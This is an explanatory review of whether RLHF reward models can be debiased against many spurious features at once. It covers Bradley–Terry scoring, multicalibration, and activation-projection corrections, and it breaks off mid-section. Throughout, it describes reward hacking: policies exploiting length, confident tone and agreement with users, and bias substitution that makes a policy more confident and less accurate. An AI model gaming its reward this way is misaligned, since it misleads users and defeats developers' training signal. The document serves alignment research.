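# Can reward models be debiased against many spurious features at once?

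## Reward models, spurious features and three meanings of "debiased"

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score representing how good the response is. Developers of language models need such a score because much of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness or clarity, cannot be checked automatically, and human graders cannot read millions of training outputs. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses. They fit a reward model to those choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

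Developers care about the true reward, which is the quality that the score should measure, but training raises the proxy reward, which is the score itself. The two differ wherever a reward model gives higher scores for surface properties such as length, tidy formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Training then pushes the language model toward these properties whether or not its answers improve, which researchers call reward hacking. Debiasing is the attempt to repair the score so that this stops happening, and the word covers several different repairs.

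### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset.

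Nothing in this objective refers to quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2,500-example subset of the Skywork preference data, which underlies many open reward models. When only one of two responses had list formatting, annotators picked that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Unless something else in the responses already accounts for those choices, a score that rises with list formatting predicts the labels better than one that ignores it, so training pushes the reward model to score list formatting higher.

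It is also unclear whether a single number can represent a preference at all. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert lists ways in which real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, can form cycles, and have many dimensions that the formula reduces to one.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so shifting the scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons therefore determine the true reward only up to such a shift. This matters for any claim that a score is "right on average".

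### What optimization does to a small bias

The policy is the language model that developers train or select for high scores. The simplest way to use a reward model on it is best-of-N, which needs no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests its corrections with best-of-N and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that uses the score as the training signal.

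Reinforcement learning usually comes with a leash. Developers maximize the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, the model from which training started. In the notation of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the best possible policy under this objective is

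$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal result of training is the reference policy with every response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the density ratio, depends on nothing but its score, $\beta$ and the normalizer.

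The exponential makes small biases dangerous. Suppose the reference policy writes two equally good responses equally often, but one is padded and the reward model gives it an extra half point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 62% preference for the padded response, which would hardly look alarming in a test set. Yet the optimal policy writes the padded response 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.05$.

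Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. Rescaling the reward does change the policy, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. As Lamparth and colleagues stress, two reward models can thus rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking. It is the limit, as $\beta$ goes to zero, of drawing one of N samples with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$, a procedure that approaches $\pi^*$ as N grows when $\beta$ is fixed.

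Removing the separate reward model does not obviously solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy then has an implicit reward, which can depend on surface features like any other reward. The paper left open how over-optimization shows up in this setting.

### The known biases

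A spurious feature is a property of a response that raises or lowers the proxy reward without itself changing the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues formalize the second condition by requiring that the expected true reward not vary with the feature when the prompt and all other listed features are held fixed. They define this relative to an audit distribution, the fixed collection of prompts and responses used to test the reward model. Whether a feature counts as spurious can therefore depend on which other features are listed and which responses are in the test.

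The best-documented candidates are these:

- Length. Researchers have reported it since the first uses of RLHF on language models. Some newer reward models err the other way and mark down verbose correct answers, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026).
- Formatting, such as lists and paragraph breaks. It is easy to measure: *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts line breaks for paragraphs and characters for length. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models preferred the structured version of a response 89.5% of the time.
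- Confident tone. Reward models tend to score "The answer is 12" above the same answer behind "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and they do so even when the answer is wrong.
- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy. Fein and colleagues test for it by taking questions that a reward model gets right, adding a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, and checking whether the wrong answer now scores higher.
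- Answer position. Move the correct option from A through to D, or from first to last in a sentence, and the scores shift.
- Resemblance to a particular model's style. Here the measurement is a correlation between the score and how much more probable a text is under one language model than under a panel of others.

Reward models have many other biases. Lamparth and colleagues also collect reports of reward models that respond to redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and of some that inherit value leanings from the underlying language model. Written instructions to the labeller do not reliably prevent such biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model built from a weighted list of named qualities put a positive weight on sycophancy when trained on labels from Google's Gemma model, even though Gemma had been given a constitution that explicitly discourages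 sycophancy. The weight was near zero with labels from Qwen and negative with labels from GPT-OSS.

Length bias is hard to isolate, even with a response pair built for the purpose. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the base response to a question about the benefits of exercise is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The padded version takes 41 words to list the same three benefits, with "muscular fortification" in place of stronger muscles. A reward model that scores the padded version higher is presumably rewarding length, but that version also contains more jargon and adds one useful detail (at least 30 minutes daily).

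When style and substance conflict, reward models do badly. *SteerRM* (2026) recalls that many of them fall to near-random accuracy on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pits correct content against attractive style. The five reward models that Liu and colleagues started from averaged 52.5% there, where guessing gives 50%. On a second set, which they built from human votes that went against style, four of the five picked the human favourite less than 37% of the time. (That set selects for conflict, so it says little about how often such failures occur in ordinary use.)

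None of this proves that any given preference is a bias, since people may like lists for good reasons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore accepts an explanation as a potential bias only if the reward model disagrees with a clear human preference, and if rewriting the responses in either direction changes the scores as the explanation predicts.

### Three things a repair can achieve

Suppose a developer announces a reward model debiased for length. This could mean any of the following.

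A reward model is debiased in the sense of invariance if its score does not respond to the feature, so padding an answer without changing anything else leaves the score the same. Researchers check this with rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model amplify the feature and then rewrite the result back, so that both answers in the comparison carry traces of machine rewriting. Researchers cannot always change one feature independently of the others. For example, an answer of a fixed short length can hold only so many exclamation marks.

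Under accuracy by group, the score is right on average over responses that have the feature, and also over those that lack it. The score can still respond to length if longer answers really are better. A score fitted to comparisons also needs a common scale across prompts, because of the free shift described above. *InfAlign* (2024) shows how far off an untreated score can be by comparing the scores of 100 reference-policy responses with their ranks for ten random prompts. For most prompts the two diverge significantly, by an amount that differs from prompt to prompt.

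"Debiased" can mean robust under optimization, so that a policy trained on the reward model's score does not exploit the feature. The test is to train a policy on the score and check whether its responses have shifted along the feature without increasing true reward.

These can come apart completely. Imagine a policy whose answers are half long and half short. In each half 60% are correct, and a correct answer has true reward 1, a wrong one 0. Of the long answers 90% sound confident, of the short ones 30%, and tone has nothing to do with correctness. Length and tone are then both spurious. Now take three possible scores:

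- The tone-only score gives 1 to confident answers and 0 to the rest.
- The offsetting score starts at 0.45, adds 0.5 for a confident tone and subtracts 0.3 for length.
- The correctness-first score gives 1 to every correct answer, 0.5 to long wrong answers and 0 to short wrong ones.

Working out what happens with best-of-16, with ties broken at random, gives this:

| Score | Effect of padding an answer | Average error, long / short | Long answers after selection (50% before) | Correct answers after selection (60% before) |
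|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone-only | none | +0.3 / −0.3 | 75% | 60% |
| Offsetting | −0.3 | 0 / 0 | 7% | 60% |
| Correctness-first | +0.5 if wrong | +0.2 / 0 | 50% | almost 100% |

The tone-only score is perfectly invariant to length, and selection still makes the answers longer, because confident answers happen to be long. The offsetting score is exactly right on average for long answers and for short ones. But it gets there by letting a bonus for tone cancel a penalty for length, and selection pulls the two apart by hunting for short confident answers. The correctness-first score fails both static tests, yet selection does no damage, since with 16 samples there is practically always a correct answer and the length bonus never comes into play. (It does with fewer samples. At best-of-2 the share of long answers rises to 54%, so even this robustness holds only for a given amount of optimization.)

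The example is more favorable than practice, because the test responses come from the same policy to which selection is then applied. It also shows how easily one property can be mistaken for another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes its reward model as nearly invariant to length on mathematical answers because the average score barely changes across length bins, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The offsetting score in the example would also produce a perfectly flat curve. A flat curve is evidence about group averages and does not by itself establish that padding an answer leaves its score unchanged.

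### The dispute

There are three positions on whether developers can remove a reward model's reliance on many spurious features at once, or whether each removal only shifts exploitation to the features that remain. The first comes from learning theory and offers a guarantee. Developers fix a large class of groups in advance and require the score to be right on average in every group (multiaccuracy) or, more strictly, right at each predicted value within every group (multicalibration). *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes multiaccuracy as much easier to achieve but considerably weaker. The second position rests on practical results. Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues edit finished reward models, correct several known biases, and report little loss of general accuracy or response quality. The third position is that the pressure to exploit the reward model remains after the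 repair. Lamparth and colleagues call the result bias substitution, and in their main experiment a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists a closely related concern as an open problem, that fixing hackable rewards one at a time leaves the harder-to-catch hacks in place. Fein and Lamparth are the first two authors on both of their papers, so the second and third positions do not come from rival groups. The positions differ partly because they concern different properties. The guarantee concerns accuracy by group, most of the practical results concern invariance and benchmark accuracy, and the argument for substitution concerns what happens under optimization.

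## The case that one guarantee can cover many features: multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Researchers first proposed correcting a model on many groups at once to make its predictions about people fairer. A model can do well on a whole population but badly on a minority within it, and a developer who checks a few familiar minorities can still miss errors where they overlap. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, asked for meaningful predictions in every group, including overlapping ones, that a chosen class of computations can identify. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned a weaker condition from the same work into a procedure for repairing a finished model. The procedure needs only a fairly small labelled sample and the ability to query the model.

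The mathematics works just as well when the groups contain answers instead of people. One group could be long answers, and another could be long answers in a confident tone that agree with the user. No published work appears to have applied either condition to the spurious features of a trained reward model, so the application below is an inference from the general theory.

### What the score has to predict

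Both conditions compare predictions with outcomes, but a Bradley–Terry score on its own is not a prediction of any outcome. The model can instead predict how often a response would beat a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt. Let $W = 1$ if a judge prefers response $y$ to the random response and $W = 0$ otherwise, and let $f(x, y)$ be the predicted probability that $W = 1$ for prompt $x$. These predictions share one scale across prompts, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

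*InfAlign* builds a reward of nearly this kind, which it calls "calibrated reward" and defines as the probability that a response outscores a random reference response, with ties counting half. Training on this reward under a KL penalty gives the best achievable trade-off between that penalty and the win rate over the reference policy, so win probability is a sensible training target. *InfAlign* also reports less reward hacking after calibration. But it determines wins from the reward model's own scores, so the ranking of responses to each prompt doesn't change, and a padded answer that outranked a better one still does. Correcting a bias requires judgments from outside the reward model, either from people or from a judge that the developer has better reason to trust.

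### The two conditions

A group is a function $g(x, y)$ that equals 1 for the prompt–response pairs in the group and 0 for all others. The developer picks a class $\mathcal{G}$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. The prediction $f$ is multiaccurate if

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\,\big(f(x,y) - W\big)\big]\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

where the average runs over the audit distribution. Kim and colleagues also allow $g$ to take any value between −1 and 1, which covers graded features such as a rescaled word count.

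The left-hand side is the group's share of the data times its average error, so the guarantee is weaker for rare features. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a group that makes up half of all responses can have an average error of at most 0.02. For a group that makes up 2% of responses, the limit is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

Multicalibration demands more. Within each group, the outcomes must match the predictions at every predicted value $v$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the version

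$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{v} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x,y) = v\}\,(v - W)\big]\Big| \le \alpha,$$

which adds up the errors at all predicted values before comparing them with the tolerance. If predictions vary continuously, the developer sorts them into bands, say 0.6 to 0.7, and checks each band.

Read as a predicted chance of being correct, the offsetting score from the earlier best-of-16 example is perfectly multiaccurate on long and short answers but far from multicalibrated on them. It gives long hedged answers 0.15, although 60% of them are correct, like every other kind. Enforcing multicalibration on length alone moves every answer to 0.6, which removes the bonus for tone even though tone isn't in the class. Best-of-16 then picks at random, and it can't do better because the original score contained no information about correctness. The same treatment helps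 the correctness-first score more. Its long answers with a score of 0.5 are all wrong, so they drop to 0, and the score becomes perfect.

In the example, each score value within a length group belongs to one kind of answer. But a real reward model gives the same score to answers with many different mixtures of features, and the errors in those scores can cancel.

### The correction algorithm

To make a model multiaccurate, a developer repeats a simple correction:

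1. Using labelled data, compute each group's share times its average error.
2. If no group exceeds the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise take the worst group and shift all predictions in it by its average error, downward if they were too high and upward if they were too low.
4. Return to the first step, since the shift may have disturbed groups that overlap with this one.

The procedure for multicalibration is the same, except that the developer checks and shifts predictions for slices of groups, such as long answers with predictions between 0.6 and 0.7.

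It is not obvious that this ever ends, because repairing one group can spoil another. The proof that it does end tracks the mean squared error over all the data. Let $p$ be the group's share and $\delta = \mathbb{E}[f - W \mid g = 1]$ its average error. Subtracting a constant $d$ from the group's predictions reduces the squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - W)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{new}} - W)^2\big] = p\,\big(2d\delta - d^2\big).$$

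The reduction is largest at $d = \delta$, where it equals $p\delta^2$, the group's mass times the squared gap. If a shift pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, the developer moves it back to the boundary, which reduces the error further because every outcome is 0 or 1.

The developer shifts a group only when $p|\delta| > \alpha$. Since $p$ is at most 1, each shift reduces the squared error by $p\delta^2 \ge (p\delta)^2 > \alpha^2$. The squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are fewer than $1/\alpha^2$ shifts. A shift may make predictions worse for overlapping groups, but it always lowers the total error, so the procedure can never return to an earlier state. Kim and colleagues use multiplicative shifts and a different loss, and get a bound of the same form.

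This bound on corrections does not depend on the number of groups, so it is the same for ten groups as for ten million, although checking more groups takes more labelled data. This is the basis of the theoretical case for correcting many features together.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the audit distribution contains equal numbers of long confident, long hedged, short confident and short hedged answers. The class consists of four overlapping groups: long, short, confident and hedged.

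| | Long, confident | Long, hedged | Short, confident | Short, hedged | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Model at the start | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Lower "long" by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Lower "confident" by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Raise "hedged" by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The last column compares predictions with the win rate of each kind of answer. Against individual verdicts of 0 or 1, every figure would be 0.245 higher, because even a perfect forecast of 50% misses each single verdict by a half.)

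At the start, the model overrates long answers by 0.2 on average and confident answers by the same amount. It scores short answers and hedged answers correctly on average. Lowering the scores of long answers by 0.2 removes $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$ of squared error but leaves hedged answers 0.1 too low on average. A developer who cared only about length would stop here, with confident answers still overrated by 0.2 relative to hedged ones, as they were at the start.

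The next shift lowers "confident" by 0.1 and removes another 0.005, but it partly undoes the first repair by leaving long answers 0.05 too low. The third shift raises "hedged" by 0.1, which removes the last 0.005 and corrects all the remaining errors. At a tolerance of 0.04, the general bound allows more than 600 shifts, but this example needed only three.

The example ends with every prediction correct because each of the model's errors was the sum of a part due to length and a part due to tone. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, show that for squared error, procedures of this kind converge to the closest approximation to the true win probabilities that the developer can build by adding up corrections from the class. Errors that no such sum can express remain. Suppose the model had been 0.1 too high on long confident and short hedged answers, and 0.1 too low on long hedged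 and short confident ones. The long, short, confident and hedged groups would then each have an average error of zero, so the algorithm would stop before its first shift, with every prediction wrong by 0.1. It can correct these errors only if the class contains combinations of features as well as single features.

### Too many groups to list

Twenty yes-or-no features produce 87,440 groups defined by at most four features each. Kim and colleagues avoid listing such groups by training a small model, the auditor, to predict the large model's errors. Where the auditor succeeds, the large model has a systematic error, and the developer shifts its predictions to correct it. The guarantee covers the groups the auditor can find, and finding them can be computationally hard in the worst case.

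They tested this on a classifier that guesses gender from photographs, trained on more than 200,000 faces. On a second collection of photographs, it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. The auditor used a compressed encoding of each image, with no labels for race or gender. After seven rounds, the error fell to 11.3% for women, and from 20.4% to 8.2% for black women. In a harder test with only 855 faces for auditing, the error on dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. Retraining the classifier's last two layers on the same faces instead reduced that error to 6.8%, but this requires access to the network.

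In the first test, the repair raised the error for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" theorem, but it allows the new error on a group to be up to three times the old one, plus an allowance that grows with the tolerance. A developer who corrects a reward model this way should expect to lose some accuracy on the kinds of answer that it already scored well.

The most suggestive result for spurious features is that the auditor may have found one nobody had listed. In the first round, the images with the least sign of error were all men in suits, so the classifier had perhaps learned to treat a suit as evidence of a man, though this rests on a handful of images. The choice of encoding also mattered. Auditing with the classifier's own internal layers left errors of 13.6% and 17.0% on dark-skinned women, compared with 12.5% using an encoding from a separate network that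 had not learned the task. If the same holds for text, one should probably audit a reward model with embeddings from a different model.

There is some precedent for forming groups of texts. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) studies scores that estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be a hallucination. According to Ye and Li, its groups are clusters of similar embeddings or categories assigned by a language model.

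A reward model with low overall error may still be inaccurate for some groups. In Ye and Li's simulations, a flexible model (a random forest) often had lower overall error than a linear model but could still have larger errors on subgroups. They also find that further calibration can raise overall error. The proof above establishes steady progress when the averages are exact, but on a finite sample the later rounds increasingly fit noise, so they recommend stopping early.

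### The nearest applications

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closest to a multicalibrated reward model. It studies language models prompted to choose between two answers, and treats each known bias as a set of groups of comparisons. For position bias, it groups comparisons by which answer came first; for verbosity, by whether one answer is shorter than the other, equal or longer; and for model family, by which of the answers come from the judge's own family. The judge is biased on a group if, within some band of confidence, its average confidence in an answer differs from the rate at which people prefer that answer. On five benchmarks, the paper's correction reduced multicalibration error, both for groups the developer specified and for unspecified groups, and improved the judge's predictions.

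How can a correction help a group that nobody specified? The procedure works on an embedding of the comparison, and the paper bounds the bias left on group $g$ by

$$\text{bias}_g \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\tau + P(I)\,\big(\lambda_I \varphi_I + \psi_I \chi_I\big)}{P(g \text{ and } I)},$$

where $I$ runs over the confidence bands. The term $\alpha\tau$ is the slack that calibration leaves. The first product concerns what the embedding hides: $\lambda$ measures hidden errors of the judge and $\varphi$ hidden group membership. The second concerns what it reveals, with $\psi$ for how badly the available corrections approximate the group and $\chi$ mainly for the systematic error still visible. One small factor makes a whole product small. The embedding need not reveal which answer is longer if it reveals where the judge goes wrong.

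The protection can also fail completely. Suppose people always prefer the first answer in half of comparisons and never in the other half, and the embedding doesn't indicate which half a comparison belongs to. A judge that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 0.5 on each half. Giving the calibrator the group label sets $\varphi$ and $\psi$ to zero, and only the slack remains. So listing the known biases is worthwhile even with a method that catches some unlisted ones.

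A reward model's pairwise probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ has the same form as the judge's confidence, so a developer could put it through the same procedure. But the corrected probabilities might not match any set of reward scores. Take answers A, B and C of 100, 140 and 190 words, where the model gives B a 55% chance against A, C a 55% chance against B, and therefore C a 60% chance against A. Suppose the audit shows that the model overrates an answer by 15 points whenever it is more than 1.5 times as long as its rival. This applies only to C against A, so C's chance drops to 45%. Now B is favored over A, C over B, and A over C, which is impossible if each answer has a single score. Predicting each response's win rate against a random reference response avoids the problem, because each response keeps one number.

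The drawback is that ordinary preference data mostly compare responses with each other, not with a draw from the reference policy. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) partly addresses this with a formula for estimating groupwise calibration error from the winners and losers of comparisons. The formula assumes that every item is either positive or negative and that the developer knows the share of positives, which are strong assumptions for answers to open-ended questions.

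Most existing work on calibrating rewards does not use a rich class of groups. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) takes length as its case study. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures how well reward models' probabilities match outcomes on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a model must pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate, though not always, and the measure averages over whole datasets. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows why an average may not be enough. It uses about a hundred labels to debias and calibrate a language model, which then serves as the reward for training on mathematics. The trained policy gained 4.65 points on the MATH500 benchmark, as much as when it was trained with an answer key. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the calibration did not hold, and the reward did worse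 than the answer key. Hard problems are a group in the sense used here, and an obvious one to add to the class.

### Guarantees about groups of people

Two other lines of work have similar names or similar mathematics but different goals. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims to preserve disagreement between annotators by replacing the single reward model with a weighted collection of them. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, then reward models with 70% of the weight should score it higher. Finding a perfect collection is NP-hard even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses, but on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models suffice for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. In practice, the method adds one model at a time, each trained on the remaining calibration error, much as the algorithm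 above adds corrections.

The squared error is averaged over all pairs of responses, not within groups defined by features. A collection of reward models with an average squared error of 0.01 could still have an error of 0.5 on pairs with a feature that appears in only 2% of the data. Even a collection with zero error would reproduce the annotators' own shortcuts. If 70% of annotators pick whichever response has bullet points, 70% of the reward models will too.

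In Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the groups consist of users, and the guarantee concerns the policy itself. Training a separate policy for each group does not work when groups overlap, because a user in three groups can receive only one of the three. Training one for each pattern of overlap could mean $2^K$ policies for $K$ groups. Their method learns a single policy that takes a user's groups into account, such that no fixed distribution over responses would be much preferable to any group on average. They measure success by distortion, the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed distribution divided by the benefit it actually gets. With enough data the bound on every group's distortion approaches

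$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. That is about 1.08 for $b = 1$ and 2.5 for $b = 5$. It grows because perfectly reliable choices no longer show how strongly anyone prefers anything. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under a method that ignores groups.

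This result covers many overlapping groups at once and, unlike multiaccuracy and multicalibration, extends the guarantee to the policy. But it applies to a single prompt with a fixed set of responses, whereas a language model can write anything. It also doesn't protect against a bias that all users share.

### What a corrected score still rewards

The labels limit every guarantee in this section. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the preprint version of the original paper, identifies two sources of discrimination in a model. The training data may be biased, or the analysis may add biases that the data do not support. The paper's method addresses only the second. The first is a serious worry for reward models. If part of the annotators' preference for lists in the Skywork data is unrelated to quality, a multiaccurate reward model will reproduce it. Worse,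 a reward model that ignored lists would have an average error on responses with lists, and the algorithm would "correct" this by raising their scores.

The corrected score also still depends on the features in the class. In the four-cell example, the final model gives long answers 0.1 more than short answers of the same tone, because long answers won that much more often in the verdicts. This may be right on average, if the longer answers in the data tend to contain more. But suppose someone pads a short hedged answer without adding anything of substance. It now belongs with the long hedged answers, and its predicted win rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because of how often the other answers in that group won. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* states that its definition of bias concerns averages over a distribution, as opposed to tests that alter an input, such as swapping the order of the two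 answers. A policy that learns to pad also changes the distribution. The figure of 0.6 was correct for the long hedged answers in the audit, but it becomes too high once padded answers make up much of the group.

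## The case that several biases can be removed with current methods

Most practical debiasing methods aim for invariance rather than accuracy within each group. They edit a finished reward model or change its training so that the score carries less information about length, tone or formatting. Most papers test a correction for one feature at a time. Fewer test several corrections at once, and those tests are weaker.

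### Projecting biases out of the activations

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a small reward head. The model converts the prompt and response into an activation vector $h$, a list of often several thousand numbers. The reward head turns $h$ into a score, usually a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. If the model represents length or hedging as a direction in the space of these vectors, a developer can remove the component of $h$ along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

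Fein and colleagues find the directions by subtraction. For length, they took grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and had a language model expand concise correct solutions into verbose ones. The average activation on the verbose solutions minus the average on the concise ones, rescaled to unit length, gives a length probe $p$. For hedging, the two sets contain identical answers with and without an expression of doubt. The correction subtracts whatever part of $h$ lies along the probes:

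$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\, p_k,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ means full removal.

When probes for different biases overlap, subtracting an activation's component along each one separately removes the shared part twice. With probes $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of $(1, 1)$, separate subtraction leaves $(-0.84, -0.12)$, which reverses the sign of the first feature instead of removing it. Fein and colleagues avoid this by first making the probes perpendicular to each other, so full removal leaves exactly zero along both.

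With a linear reward head, the corrected score at full removal is

$$w \cdot h_{\text{null}} = w \cdot h - \sum_k (w \cdot p_k)(p_k \cdot h).$$

The procedure therefore just deletes the components of $w$ that point along the probes. This takes little compute, and it suggests why several corrections can coexist, because a handful of directions is a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. The reward model also loses all the information it used from those directions, including anything useful.

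The tests covered four strong reward models and an older, weaker one built on DeBERTa. One of the strong models, from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. After the length correction, the figures were 82% and 76%. The DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, preferring the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The correction brought these figures to 46% and 47%, so the model's high accuracy on verbose solutions had come entirely from a preference for length.

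Hedging a correct answer originally lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the correction removed almost all of this drop. But an ideal reward model would still prefer a direct answer to a hedged one when the answer is right, and the correction weakened that preference. On mathematics questions they could answer, the four strong models had almost always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged copy of it. After the correction, they did so only 60% to 74% of the time.

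The strength of the correction also needs tuning for each model. Fein and colleagues attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half-strength removal left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

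With all the corrections applied together, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This is the best evidence that several corrections can be combined in one reward model, though it is a little weaker than the average makes it look. The DeBERTa model scores 26% on a benchmark where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The other four lost 1.0 point on average, and the worst-affected lost 1.9. The statistical test for harmlessness allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. More importantly, the combined test measured accuracy and the distribution of scores, but did not measure each bias again with all the corrections applied.

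Fein and colleagues also tested the length probe when reward models selected among 64 candidate answers per prompt. On GSM8K, the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The strong models changed by at most 0.2 points, but their original scores had hardly depended on length in this test. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, selection with the corrected score beat selection with the original for four of the five models, with length-adjusted win rates between 51% and 54%. For the fifth model, the corrected score did worse, with a win rate of 46%.

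The same experiment exposes a problem with how researchers measure length bias. The correction by Huang and colleagues estimates the relation between score and length over a whole dataset. On the AlpacaEval candidates, it reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average absolute correlation was 0.116, no better than the 0.10 without correction. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so a developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have wrongly concluded that the correction reduced length bias in best-of-N selection.

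### Where projection fails

The same method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agree or disagree with a suggestion in the user's message, then measured two kinds of agreement. Agreement is harmful when a user's wrong suggestion makes the reward model favor that answer over the right one it would otherwise have favored. It is useful when a correct suggestion makes the model favor the right answer instead of a wrong one.

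Removing the probe lowered harmful agreement from 44% to 38% and useful agreement from 51% to 27%, on average across the five models and four datasets. The worst case was the Allen Institute model on mathematics, where useful agreement fell from 96% to 28% and harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on reward models' activations and scored them by how often they ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. For length, the scores ran from 0.84 to 1.00, and removing a single direction brought most of them near chance. Classifiers trained to distinguish harmful from useful agreement scored only 0.49 to 0.77. The reward models apparently represent agreement with the user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so there is no clean direction to remove. Resemblance to a particular model's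 style was also hard to remove by simple means because it is entangled with content.

### Holding neurons at their typical values

Projection needs pairs of answers that differ in the target feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* needs only a way to count it. The method suppresses five features together: length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap, which is the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. On 500 examples from RewardBench, it correlates the activation of every neuron with each of the five counts. For each feature it picks the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method holds all the chosen neurons at their median values $m^*$ and compares

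$$r(x, y_1; m^*) - r(x, y_2; m^*).$$

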